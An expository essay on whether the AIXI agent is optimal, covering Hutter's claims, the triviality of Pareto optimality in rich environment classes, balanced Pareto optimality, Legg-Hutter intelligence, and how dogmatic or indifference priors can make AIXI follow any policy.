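# Is AIXI optimal? The optimality claims made for it, their refutations, and what survives

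## What AIXI is and what was claimed for it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can in a world it does not know. Marcus Hutter defined it in April 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities of what will follow. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, averages the predictions of all computable rules, with more weight on the simple ones, to predict a sequence whose rule is unknown. AIXI plans as decision theory prescribes, but replaces the unknown probabilities with an average like Solomonoff's.

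No computer can run AIXI. It is useful as an ideal, a definition of the best possible behaviour that practical agents might approximate, so its value depends largely on whether it is optimal. An ordinary algorithm that isn't optimal may still be useful because it is fast or good enough. Hutter argued in 2000 that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and much of the later theory consists of attempts to give that phrase a precise meaning under which it is true.

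### Agent, environment, value

An agent and an environment interact in numbered steps. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, for every history. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action. There are finitely many possible actions and percepts.

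This setting assumes very little about the environment, which may react to something the agent did a million steps ago. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards) assumes instead that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past. The environment may also contain traps, which the agent cannot leave once it has entered them. And since the whole history counts as the agent's situation, no situation repeats, so the agent cannot try a different action in the same one.

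The agent is meant to maximize its total reward, but over an endless future that total may be infinite, and averaging does not always help. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that earns nothing until it first takes action b, then receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the step at which it took b. An agent with a known lifespan should wait until the last step, but if its lifespan is infinite, waiting longer always increases the reward, so it waits forever and earns nothing.

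The usual remedy is discounting. Fix weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that are never negative and have a finite sum, and write Γₜ for the weight that remains from step t on, so Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …. The value of policy π in environment ν after a history h that ends just before step t is

V(π, ν | h) = (1/Γₜ) × the expected sum of γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …

Before anything has happened, this is written V(π, ν). The highest value any policy can reach in ν, given h, is V*(ν | h). Dividing by Γₜ keeps every value between 0 and 1. Without this division, the value of every policy in every environment would shrink to zero over time, and a theorem that two values approach each other would be trivially true.

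### How far ahead the agent looks

The weights determine how much of the future matters. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the effective horizon as the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is at most ε, so that at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight falls after the next k steps. The horizon is bounded if, for every ε, it stays below some fixed number however old the agent gets. The table gives Leike's formulas for four kinds of discounting and their values at ε = 0.1. The formula in the last row includes a factor of 2 that is missing from the original.

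| Discounting | Weight γₜ | Effective horizon | At step 100 | At step 900 | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime, m = 1,000 | equal up to step m, then 0 | (m − t + 1)(1 − ε) | 811 | 91 | yes |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | γ^t | ln ε / ln γ | 45 | 45 | yes |
| Power, β = 2 | t^(−β) | (ε^(1/(1−β)) − 1) t | about 900 | about 8,100 | no, grows like t |
| Subgeometric | e^(−√t) / √t | −2√t ln ε + (ln ε)² | about 51 | about 143 | no, grows like √t |

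Geometric discounting is the standard choice in practice. Hutter objects that it gives the agent a fixed horizon, and any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess. Power discounting avoids picking a time scale in advance, because the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this natural, and remarks that people of age k seldom plan for more than about the next k years. The choice of discounting matters because several optimality theorems hold only for a horizon that grows without limit, and others only for a bounded one.

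### The class of environments

AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below. These environments are called lower semicomputable. The program produces better and better lower bounds that converge to each true probability, but it need not compute how close they are. The class is infinite but countable, because there are only countably many programs, so every environment in it can be given a positive weight while the total stays finite.

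For some environments in this class, the program may stop producing percepts after a certain history, and the probabilities for the next percept then add up to less than 1. An environment is called a semimeasure if its probabilities may fall short in this way, and a measure if they always add up to 1. No algorithm can tell which programs define measures, so a list of all computable environments has to include some that are only semimeasures.

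Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give two readings of the probability missing from a semimeasure. It may be the chance that the interaction ends, in effect the agent's death, or it may represent ignorance about what comes next. The usual value function treats it as a future without reward. In their example (with the rewards halved here so that none exceeds 1), a safe action gives a reward of 1/2. A risky action gives a reward of 1, but has a one-in-two chance of ending the environment at that step, before the reward arrives. With weights γₜ = 2^(−t), always choosing the safe action has value 1/2, and always choosing the risky one has value 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The choice of reading matters little for the classical results. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the use of semimeasures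 primarily a technical trick.

### The mixture, and AIXI itself

An agent that knew the true environment, written μ, could simply compute the best policy for it. AIXI does not know μ. It gives each environment ν in the class a positive prior weight w(ν), with weights that sum to at most 1, and averages:

ξ(percepts | actions) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) × ν(percepts | actions)

This average, ξ, is the Bayes mixture. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule updates each environment's weight by multiplying it by the probability that environment assigned to those percepts and dividing by the probability ξ assigned to them.

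A universal prior gives every environment in the class a positive weight. Hutter's choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on some fixed universal computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long starts with 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. An almost equivalent way to define ξ is to feed the universal computer a program made of random coin flips and use the probabilities of its outputs. Both definitions depend on the choice of universal computer, and this dependence is harmless for prediction but turns out to be serious for AIXI.

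AIXI is a policy that, with this universal prior, maximises V(π, ξ | h) after every history h. To find its next action, one would work backwards from the distant future, taking the maximum value over actions at each of the agent's moves and the ξ-weighted average over percepts at each of the environment's moves. Under the assumptions above, such a policy always exists, but there can be several because two actions may tie.

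The mixture ξ is itself a member of the class, so AIXI is exactly optimal in one environment, ξ, though nobody supposes that ξ is its actual environment. Every optimality claim for AIXI is an attempt to extend some form of this optimality from ξ to the environments that ξ averages.

### Value is linear in the environment

The bridge between the two is a simple fact, which Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), states as his first theorem. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the single environments:

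V(π, ξ) = the sum over all ν of w(ν) V(π, ν)

The same equation holds after a history h, with the updated weights, because an expectation over a mixture of probability distributions is the same mixture of their expectations.

Suppose there are two environments, A with weight 0.8 and B with weight 0.2, and two actions, a and b. In A, a always gives a reward of 0.6 and b always gives 0.2. In B, a gives 0.1 and b gives 1. The discount weights are γₜ = 2^(−t), so the first reward has half of the total weight. Either action reveals the environment at once, because all four rewards differ.

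| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Always b | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| a first, then whatever is best | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| b first, then whatever is best | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The last column is 0.8 times the second plus 0.2 times the third. The Bayes-optimal policy starts with a and switches to b if the reward was only 0.1. An agent that knew the environment from the beginning would get 0.6 in A and 1 in B, a weighted average of 0.68, which is 0.09 more than the Bayes-optimal policy gets. The Bayes-optimal agent loses this 0.09 because it doesn't know the environment at the start, and in this example the whole loss comes from B, the environment it considered unlikely. In general, the best value in the mixture cannot exceed the weighted average of the best values in the single environments.

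### What AIXI learns, and what it may never learn

If the true environment μ is in the class, the predictions of the mixture ξ converge to μ's, because ξ gives any sequence of percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. If ξ kept predicting worse than μ, the ratio of its probability for the actual history to μ's would fall toward zero, which the factor w(μ) rules out. Hutter used this lower bound in 2000 to show that the expected squared errors of the one-step predictions, summed over an infinite run, total at most about 0.35 × K(μ) plus a constant. For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, that is roughly 350 plus the constant.

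Because the predictions converge, the values do too. Leike proves on-policy value convergence: for every environment μ in the class and every policy π, the difference between V(π, ξ | h) and V(π, μ | h) goes to zero with probability 1 along the histories that π produces in μ. Hutter had proved a weaker version, with convergence in the mean, in his 2005 book. For AIXI, the result means that its estimate of how well its own policy will do eventually becomes accurate.

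The agent need not know how well other policies would do. Suppose that action a gives reward 0.5 in both A and B, while action b always gives 0 in A and 1 in B. The weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, and the discount is again 2^(−t). Trying b once and then always taking the better action has value 0.25 in A and 1 in B, which makes 0.4 in the mixture. Always taking a has value 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent takes a. It learns nothing from the reward about which environment it is in, so it faces the same calculation at every step and takes a forever. If the true environment is B, the agent correctly predicts the value of its own policy, 0.5, but never tries b, even though always taking b has value 1.

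Patience can change the outcome. With geometric discounting at rate γ, trying b is worth 0.2 + 0.4γ in the mixture, which exceeds 0.5 when γ is above 0.75. So a Bayesian agent does explore, but only when exploring looks profitable under its prior and within its horizon. Hutter saw the difficulty in the first paper. He wrote that AIXI's actions would approach those of an informed agent only if the predictions also converged for the alternative actions, and he conceded that the condition he needed for this fails in some relevant environments.

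### Why the informed policy cannot be the standard

No learning agent can meet the natural standard of doing as well in every environment as a policy that knows the true environment μ from the start. Hutter's example has two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In the first environment, taking action 0 first leads to reward 1 forever, and taking action 1 first leads to reward 0 forever. In the second, these rewards are swapped. The informed policy has value 1 in both. An agent that does not know which environment it is in, and that takes action 1 first with probability p, has value 1 − p in the first and p in the second. It cannot do better than 1/2 in both, and if it does not randomise, it gets 0 in one of them. A cleverer agent would do no better, because it has to choose its first action before it has any evidence.

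Even without traps, an agent can make many errors. Suppose one of 1,024 actions is correct and the others are worth nothing. An agent that tries them in a fixed order may fail 1,023 times, although ten bits are enough to specify the right action. In problems like this, any agent's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest program for the environment, whereas in pure prediction of a computable sequence they grow at most in proportion to the length of the shortest program that generates it.

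Hutter avoided this problem by comparing each of AIXI's actions with the action the informed agent would take after the history AIXI itself has produced. A fatal first step then counts as one mistake and is not held against the agent again at every later step.

### The claims in order

The paper of April 2000 contains one optimality result that is true by construction. Hutter ranks one policy above another if its expected reward in the mixture is at least as high after every history, and AIXI ranks highest because it is defined to maximise that quantity. In later terms, it is Bayes-optimal. Hutter thought the ranking captured what people mean by intelligence. On that basis, he made it the paper's main claim that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program would learn to solve problems significantly faster. He acknowledged that he had no proof, writing that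 "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". The paper already claims that AIXI is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the share of its decisions that differ from the informed agent's tends to zero in every environment "of relevance". Hutter added that qualifier because he could not rule out strange environments in which the result would fail.

In a paper of April 2002, Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. He also proved that it is balanced Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy's gains over it outweigh its losses when the prior weights both. Both results hold for any class of environments and any positive prior, and follow from linearity in a few lines. The paper's most substantial theorem concerns self-optimizing policies, whose value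 approaches the best possible in every environment of the class. It states that if a class has any self-optimizing policy, the Bayes-optimal policy is one too. The example of the two first actions suggests that the class of all computable environments has none.

Hutter's January 2003 overview, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, repeated the description of AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent. His 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, collected the results and kept asymptotic optimality as a conjecture, which Laurent Orseau refuted in 2010. Hutter's 2012 retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still describes AIXI, with a slight hedge, as the first sound and complete account of a "universal optimal rational agent". By then, only the 2000 definition and the 2002 theorems could support the word "optimal".

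## Pareto optimality, and why every policy has it

Of the properties that Hutter proved for AIXI in 2002, Pareto optimality asks the least. A policy has it in an environment class if no other policy dominates it there. A policy σ dominates a policy π if

V(σ, ν) ≥ V(π, ν) for every ν in the class, and V(σ, ρ) > V(π, ρ) for at least one ρ in it.

The term "Pareto optimality" comes from economics, and statisticians call a closely related property admissibility. It is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to say which environments are likely. A policy made for one environment will usually beat AIXI there, but this doesn't count against AIXI's Pareto optimality as long as the policy does worse in some other environment. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI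 starts with no knowledge of our world. Google's driving software has some, but it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Hutter's proof

Hutter argued by contradiction. Suppose that some policy σ dominates the Bayes-optimal policy, π*. Then there is one inequality for each environment, and at least one of them is strict. Multiply each by the prior weight of its environment and add them all up. Every weight is positive, so the strict inequality survives the addition:

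the sum over all ν of w(ν) V(σ, ν) > the sum over all ν of w(ν) V(π*, ν)

Because value is linear in the environment, the left side is V(σ, ξ) and the right side is V(π*, ξ). So σ has a higher value in the mixture than π*. But π* has the highest value in the mixture by definition, so σ cannot exist.

The proof needs the positive weights. In the earlier example, action a gives a reward of 0.6 in the likely environment and 0.1 in the unlikely one, where action b would give 1. An agent that gives the unlikely environment no weight may take a forever, even after a reward of 0.1. A policy that switches to b after that reward dominates always taking a, because it has the same value of 0.60 in the likely environment and a value of 0.55 instead of 0.10 in the unlikely one.

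Hutter also proved a version for discounted rewards that holds after every history, with the updated weights in place of the prior ones. So AIXI can never switch to a plan that is at least as good in every environment consistent with its history and better in at least one.

Hutter did not make much of the result. He called Pareto optimality a "necessary condition for an agent aiming to be optimal" and repeated this in his later overview of AIXI. A large gain in many environments may well be worth a small loss in a few, but Pareto optimality does not account for this, so he added a balanced version that weighs gains against losses.

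### The environment that protects any policy

In 2015 Leike and Hutter proved that in any class that contains all the environments AIXI considers, every policy is Pareto optimal.

Take any policy π, and suppose that a rival σ dominates it. For now, neither policy randomises. Since σ is strictly better in some environment, the two must part somewhere: there is a history h that both can produce and after which they choose different actions. Take the first such history that makes a difference to their values, and let k be the step at which they part. Some discount weight must remain from step k on. (If the agent has a finite lifetime and the two policies part only after its end, their values are equal everywhere and neither dominates the other.)

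We can build an environment μ from h. For the first k − 1 steps, μ returns the percepts recorded in h, whatever the agent does. If the agent's action at step k is the one π takes after h, μ gives reward 1 at every step from k onward. Otherwise, it gives reward 0 at every step from k onward.

In μ, both policies go through the history h and collect the same rewards up to step k − 1. Then π gets 1 forever and σ gets 0 forever. The difference between their values is

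V(π, μ) − V(σ, μ) = Γₖ/Γ₁,

which is greater than zero. So σ is worse than π in μ, and does not dominate it after all. The difference can be tiny. With weights γₜ = 2^(−t), it is 1 if the policies part at the first step and 1/1,024 if they part at the eleventh. But a dominating policy may not be worse anywhere, by any amount, so 1/1,024 is enough.

The argument extends to policies that randomise. In this case, h is the first history after which the action probabilities of π and σ differ. Because probabilities sum to 1, π must take some action with a higher probability than σ does, and μ rewards that action. If π takes it with probability 0.5 and σ with probability 0.3, the difference in value is 0.2 × Γₖ/Γ₁, times the probability that the agent's own random choices match the actions in h.

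The proof requires μ to belong to the class, so μ must be computable. It is computable even when π is not, as with AIXI, because a program for μ doesn't have to run π. The program contains a finite list of percepts and the name of one action, and π only determines which action that is. If there are two possible actions, there are two candidate programs, and one of them computes μ. Perhaps no algorithm can determine which one, but the proof only requires that the program exists.

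The environment is simple. Leike and Hutter point out that it is a finite-state partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent sees percepts but not states. It needs k + 2 states: a starting state, one for each of the k − 1 replayed percepts, and two final states that give rewards of 1 and 0 forever. The agent can't always tell the state from the percept, because the same percept may occur several times in h. So restricting AIXI to environments of this type, a far smaller class than all computable ones, would not make Pareto optimality more informative.

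### Two bandits and a series of traps

A bandit is an environment in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and each arm's reward does not depend on the past. Suppose the class consists of two bandits. Arm A gives a reward of 0.6 in bandit 1 and 0.7 in bandit 2, while arm B gives 0.4 and 0.2. Pareto dominance then correctly ranks "always A" above "always B".

We now add an environment, trap 1, that gives a reward of 1 forever if the first pull is B and 0 forever if it is A. "Always A" has value 0 there and "always B" has value 1, so "always A" no longer dominates. But one trap is not enough to make "always B" Pareto optimal, because "B once, then A" also has value 1 in trap 1 and still does better than "always B" in both bandits. The table adds two more traps. Trap 2 gives a reward of 0.4 at the first step, whichever arm the agent pulls, and then 1 forever if the second pull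 is B and 0 forever if it is A. Trap 3 gives 0.4 at each of the first two steps, and the third pull then determines the remaining rewards by the same rule. The discount weights are again γₜ = 2^(−t).

| Policy | Bandit 1 | Bandit 2 | Trap 1 | Trap 2 | Trap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B once, then A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B twice, then A | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
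| Always B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Trap 2 keeps "B once, then A" from dominating "always B", and trap 3 does the same for "B twice, then A", but "B three times, then A" still dominates. No finite number of these traps rules out every policy of this kind. A policy's actions can also depend on the rewards it receives. A policy that pulls B once and switches to A only after a reward of 0.2 does as well as "always B" in bandit 1 and in all the traps, and gets 0.45 instead of 0.20 in bandit 2. To keep this policy from dominating, the class needs an additional trap, one that pays 0.2 at the first step.

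Leike and Hutter call such traps "buddy environments". For any policy, including "always B", the class of all computable environments contains a buddy environment for every history that can occur under that policy.

Pareto optimality does exclude some policies in classes without such traps. Take all two-armed bandits in which each arm always pays the same amount. Pulling both arms reveals everything about the bandit. If a policy goes on pulling the worse arm after that in any of these bandits, another policy can dominate it by copying it until both arms have been pulled and then always pulling the better one.

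### The same criterion in sequence prediction

Sequence prediction can help show whether the trouble comes from the agent's ability to act, because a predictor gives probabilities for the next symbol without affecting the data. Hutter applied Pareto optimality to this case in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* and proved what looks like a stronger result.

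Suppose the loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true ones. The mixture's prediction is the weighted mean of the predictions of the distributions in the class, and a weighted mean minimises the weighted sum of squared distances. Any other prediction has a larger sum, so it must be farther than the mixture from at least one of the distributions, and no other predictor can tie with the mixture across the whole class. Hutter calls this unique Pareto optimality, and he also proved it for relative entropy, a logarithmic measure of distance. For the number of errors, and for losses in general, a different predictor can tie with the mixture only if it leads to the same decisions, provided that ties between equally good decisions are always broken the same way. For the absolute distance between the probabilities, the mixture can fail to be Pareto optimal at all.

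"Unique" is easy to misread here, because many predictions can be Pareto optimal. Suppose the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9 under one rule and 0.3 under another. With equal weights, the mixture predicts 0.6. Other weights could give any prediction between 0.3 and 0.9, and all of these are Pareto optimal. The criterion excludes only predictions outside that range, such as 0.95, because 0.9 is closer to both rules' probabilities.

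If the class contains all computable distributions, Pareto optimality doesn't exclude any predictor either. Take a predictor and a rival that each name one symbol per step, and suppose they first differ at step k, after some shared history. Some computable sequence begins with that history, matches the original predictor's guesses from step k through some step n, and is all zeros after that. From step k through step n, the original predictor makes no errors on this sequence and the rival makes at least one, so the rival doesn't dominate. For squared distance, a computable distribution that stays close enough to the original predictor's probabilities from step k on rules out dominance in the same way.

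So a rich enough class makes Pareto optimality trivial whether the agent acts or only predicts. But a single choice can do more damage when the agent acts. A wrong prediction at step k adds one error, and the predictor then sees the same next symbol as any other predictor and can learn from it. In the trap environments, a single action fixes all later rewards, and the agent never sees what the other action would have brought.

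The theory of prediction can do without Pareto optimality because it has a bound on errors. Hutter showed that if a predictor who knows the true distribution μ expects to make E errors, the mixture predictor expects to make at most 2 ln(1/w(μ)) + 2√(E ln(1/w(μ))) more, where w(μ) is the prior weight of μ. For a prior weight of 1/1,000, the bound is about 180 extra errors when E is 1,000 and about 540 when E is 10,000, so the bound falls from about 18% of E to about 5%. AIXI has no comparable guarantee for its rewards in all computable environments. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Orseau argues that AIXI is difficult to prove optimal because it is an active agent rather than a passive predictor.

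### What the theorem is still worth

Hutter's 2002 theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal remains true, but an agent that acts at random is also Pareto optimal, and so is one that uses AIXI's mixture to choose the actions with the lowest expected reward. A car that steers into the nearest wall is Pareto optimal too. Google's driving software does better than that car on every road, but not in an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever for hitting the wall. Pareto optimality is a necessary condition for an optimal policy, but since every policy meets it, it is no reason to prefer AIXI to any other.

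Hutter had nearly seen this himself. In the paper on prediction, he discusses the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. He remarks there that every search or optimisation algorithm is Pareto optimal.

Pareto optimality ignores the prior's weights, so an environment built to reward one arbitrary action counts however little weight it has. I think it is right to object that such environments are absurd and shouldn't be enough to make a bad policy optimal. A universal prior does give most of them very little weight. The program for such an environment has to contain the history it replays, so if that history amounts to 1,000 random bits, the weight is around 2^(−1,000). But accepting this objection means replacing Pareto optimality with a criterion that uses the weights.

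*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still counts Pareto optimality among the "nice optimality results" for Bayesian agents, and *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as Pareto optimal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the more useful claim that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although others may do better in particular environments. Expected reward under a prior can distinguish between policies. For example, if the only environments are the two bandits, weighted equally, and trap 1, then starting with arm B is worthwhile only if trap 1 has more than about 15% of the total weight.

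## Balanced Pareto optimality and its dependence on the prior

Balanced Pareto optimality, which Hutter introduced in the same 2002 paper, does use the prior's weights. Let π* be the Bayes-optimal policy and σ any rival, and write

Δ(ν) = V(π*, ν) − V(σ, ν)

for what σ loses in environment ν compared with π*. Where σ does better, Δ(ν) is negative. Hutter's theorem is that the losses, weighted by the prior, are always at least as large as the gains:

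the sum over all ν of w(ν) Δ(ν) ≥ 0

Value is linear in the environment, so the sum equals V(π*, ξ) − V(σ, ξ). This difference is nonnegative because no policy has a higher value in ξ than π*.

In the earlier example, environment A had weight 0.8 and B had weight 0.2, and the Bayes-optimal policy tried action a first. A policy that tries b first gains 0.45 in B and loses 0.20 in A. After weighting, the gain is 0.09 and the loss is 0.16. Both policies are Pareto optimal if A and B are the only environments, but only the Bayes-optimal policy is balanced Pareto optimal.

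### What a small loss can buy

Hutter also derived a limit on the gains. Suppose σ does worse than π* in only one environment, λ. Then its gain in any other environment η is at most

(w(λ) / w(η)) × its loss in λ.

With the weights 2^(−K), this ratio doubles for every bit by which η is more complex than λ. The table gives the largest gain that a loss of 0.001 allows.

| Complexity of λ | Complexity of η | w(λ)/w(η) | Largest gain in η |
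|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | about 0.000001 |
| 10 bits | 10 bits | 1 | 0.001 |
| 10 bits | 15 bits | 32 | 0.032 |
| 10 bits | 20 bits | 1,024 | 1.024 |

No value exceeds 1, so the bound in the last row restricts nothing. Ten bits is barely more than one character of program text. If our world is 1,000 bits more complex than some toy game, the bound allows a rival to beat AIXI by the full range of values in our world while losing by 2^(−1,000) in the toy game. The theorem is about average performance, so it guarantees very little about how AIXI performs in any particular complicated environment.

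### One quantity, three names

The converse also holds. If a policy π satisfies the inequality against every other policy σ, then V(π, ξ) ≥ V(σ, ξ), so π has the highest value in the mixture. Balanced Pareto optimality is therefore equivalent to Bayes-optimality at the start, and AIXI has it because Hutter defined AIXI to be Bayes-optimal.

Leike proves that a third property coincides with these two, namely maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent, and took intelligence to be a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

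Υ(π) = the sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

By linearity, this equals V(π, ξ). The original covers only measures, and instead of discounting it requires that an environment's total reward never exceed 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence in its favour, because Legg and Hutter derived the intelligence measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

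Independent support would have to come from evidence that the measure matches what people mean by intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* applies the measure to a series of agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it is excellent at one complex game but useless in trivial environments. A program that records which action brought reward after which observation does better. It does better still if its records go back two steps, and better again if it also plans two steps ahead. Most people would expect this order, though Legg and Hutter's argument for it is informal.

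They use another example to defend the weighting by simplicity. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. "Yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, so after a dozen rounds any intelligent player says "yes". But in the thirteenth round the man will shoot anyone who says "yes". A dim player who has noticed no pattern may say "no" and survive by luck. On this view, a choice is intelligent if it follows from experience and a preference for simple hypotheses, even when it turns out badly.

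This is a good reason to judge an agent by its average result over environments rather than its result in one, but it doesn't determine the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Someone who accepts the razor still has to choose the universal computer on which to measure simplicity.

### A prior that enforces any policy

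Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the choice of universal prior. For any computable policy π, they constructed a universal prior under which AIXI follows π as long as it expects π to bring more than a minimal reward. They call this the dogmatic prior because it makes AIXI expect any departure from π to lead to hell, an environment where the reward is always 0.

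Let π be a computable deterministic policy, ξ any universal mixture, and ε a small positive number. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that, after every history h that π can produce and for which V(π, ξ | h) > ε, π's action is the only Bayes-optimal one under ξ′.

The proof begins with a new environment, ν. As long as the agent acts as π would, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ does. From the first departure onward, ν gives reward 0 forever. A program can approximate ν from below, because it can do so for ξ and can also compute π, so ν belongs to the class. Leike and Hutter then define

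ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

For ε = 0.01, the two weights are 0.5 and 0.005. Every environment in the class keeps a positive weight, at least 1/200 of what it had before, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Since ν and ξ assign the same probabilities to the percepts, the odds between them stay at 100 to 1 however long the history is. After normalisation, ν has weight 1/(1 + ε), about 0.990, and ξ has weight ε/(1 + ε), about 0.0099.

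If the agent continues with π, it expects the same rewards from ν as from ξ, so the value of π in ξ′ is V(π, ξ | h), which is more than 0.01 by assumption. If it departs from π, it gets 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Departing is therefore worth at most

(1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.0099.

This is less than 0.01, so the agent stays with π.

If the agent departed from π once and then received any reward above zero, it could rule out ν, because ν gives such a reward probability 0. But under ξ′ the expected loss from departing is far too large for the agent to try it, and nothing that happens while the agent follows π can reduce that expected loss. More patience was enough to make the agent explore in the earlier example, where it never tried the better action, but it doesn't help here because the expected punishment lasts forever.

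The agent may depart from π only if its prospects under π become very poor. Suppose the expected future value of following π, under ξ, is only 0.005, while the best alternative would bring 0.8. Departing is then worth 0.0099 × 0.8, or about 0.008, which is more than the agent would get by following π.

Choosing a smaller ε makes this exception harmless. With weights γₜ = 2^(−t), the first seven steps carry more than 99% of the total weight. Only finitely many histories have up to seven steps, and π has a positive value in ξ after each of them, so some ε lies below all of these values. With that ε, AIXI copies π for seven steps, and whatever it does later changes its value by less than 0.01 in any environment, computable or not. If the agent has a finite lifetime, π need not be computable, since a program can store π's actions in a finite table. Every deterministic policy is then the only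 optimal one, along its own histories, for some universal prior.

### Two wrong bits out of three

Suppose an agent predicts a computable sequence of bits and gets reward 1 for each correct bit and 0 for each wrong one. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π will also get only a third of the bits right, while random guessing gets half.

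With weights γₜ = 2^(−t), the value of π is 4/7 just before a correct bit, 2/7 one step earlier and 1/7 two steps earlier. Even the lowest of these, about 0.14, is far more than the 0.0099 that AIXI would expect from changing a guess, so AIXI keeps following π. The estimates under ξ converge to these true values and are never zero, so if ε = 0.01 is too large at some early step, a smaller ε will work. AIXI soon learns to predict each bit almost with certainty, but it still gives the wrong answer because it expects eternal punishment for the right one.

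The effect disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward. When π is about to guess wrong, the expected reward under ξ is near 0 for that guess and near 1 for the opposite guess. Under ξ′ the opposite guess is worth only about 0.0099, but that is enough for the agent to try it. The reward it then receives refutes ν. Hutter had already proved in his 2005 book that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with a horizon of one step.

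But an agent with such a short horizon can't do most of what agents are meant to do. *Universal Intelligence* describes a playground slide where the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. An agent that looks only one step ahead will always rest, even though climbing and sliding brings more than five times as much reward over two steps.

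The dogmatic prior has the same effect in other tasks. In a bandit, it can keep AIXI on any arm whose expected reward is not zero, so AIXI can end up following the "always B" policy from the previous section. In a Markov decision process, AIXI may repeat the same loop forever if the loop gives any reward.

### A machine that scrambles the actions

Leike and Hutter's second construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy optimal at once, but it applies only to agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new universal machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key and flips the agent's action at each step where the key has a 1. It then runs the rest of the program on the original machine, with the altered actions as input.

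Under the universal prior, the machine's input bits are random, so all keys are equally likely. If m = 2 and the agent takes actions 0 and 1, the four keys turn them into 01, 00, 11 and 10, each with probability 1/4. Any other two actions lead to the same four results with the same probabilities. The agent's actions therefore don't affect the percepts it expects during its lifetime. All policies have the same value, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

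This machine is much stranger than the one that defines the dogmatic prior. All its programs are at least as long as the agent's lifetime, and the result fails if that lifetime exceeds the length of the key.

### Scores near zero and near one

Legg-Hutter intelligence can be measured with a different prior from the one the agent uses. Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains both hell and heaven, an environment that gives reward 1 forever. AIXI gets the highest score of any agent when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. The lowest score goes to an agent that minimises expected reward under the same mixture.

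Computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score that a policy can reach. With weights γₜ = 2^(−t), a program that copies AIXI's first ten actions scores within 1/1,024 of AIXI. If there are four possible percepts, the program needs a table of 349,525 actions, one for each sequence of percepts it might see before any of those ten actions. Such a program exists, although no algorithm can compute AIXI's actions in general. AAnother program can approximate the score of the agent that minimises its reward in the same way.

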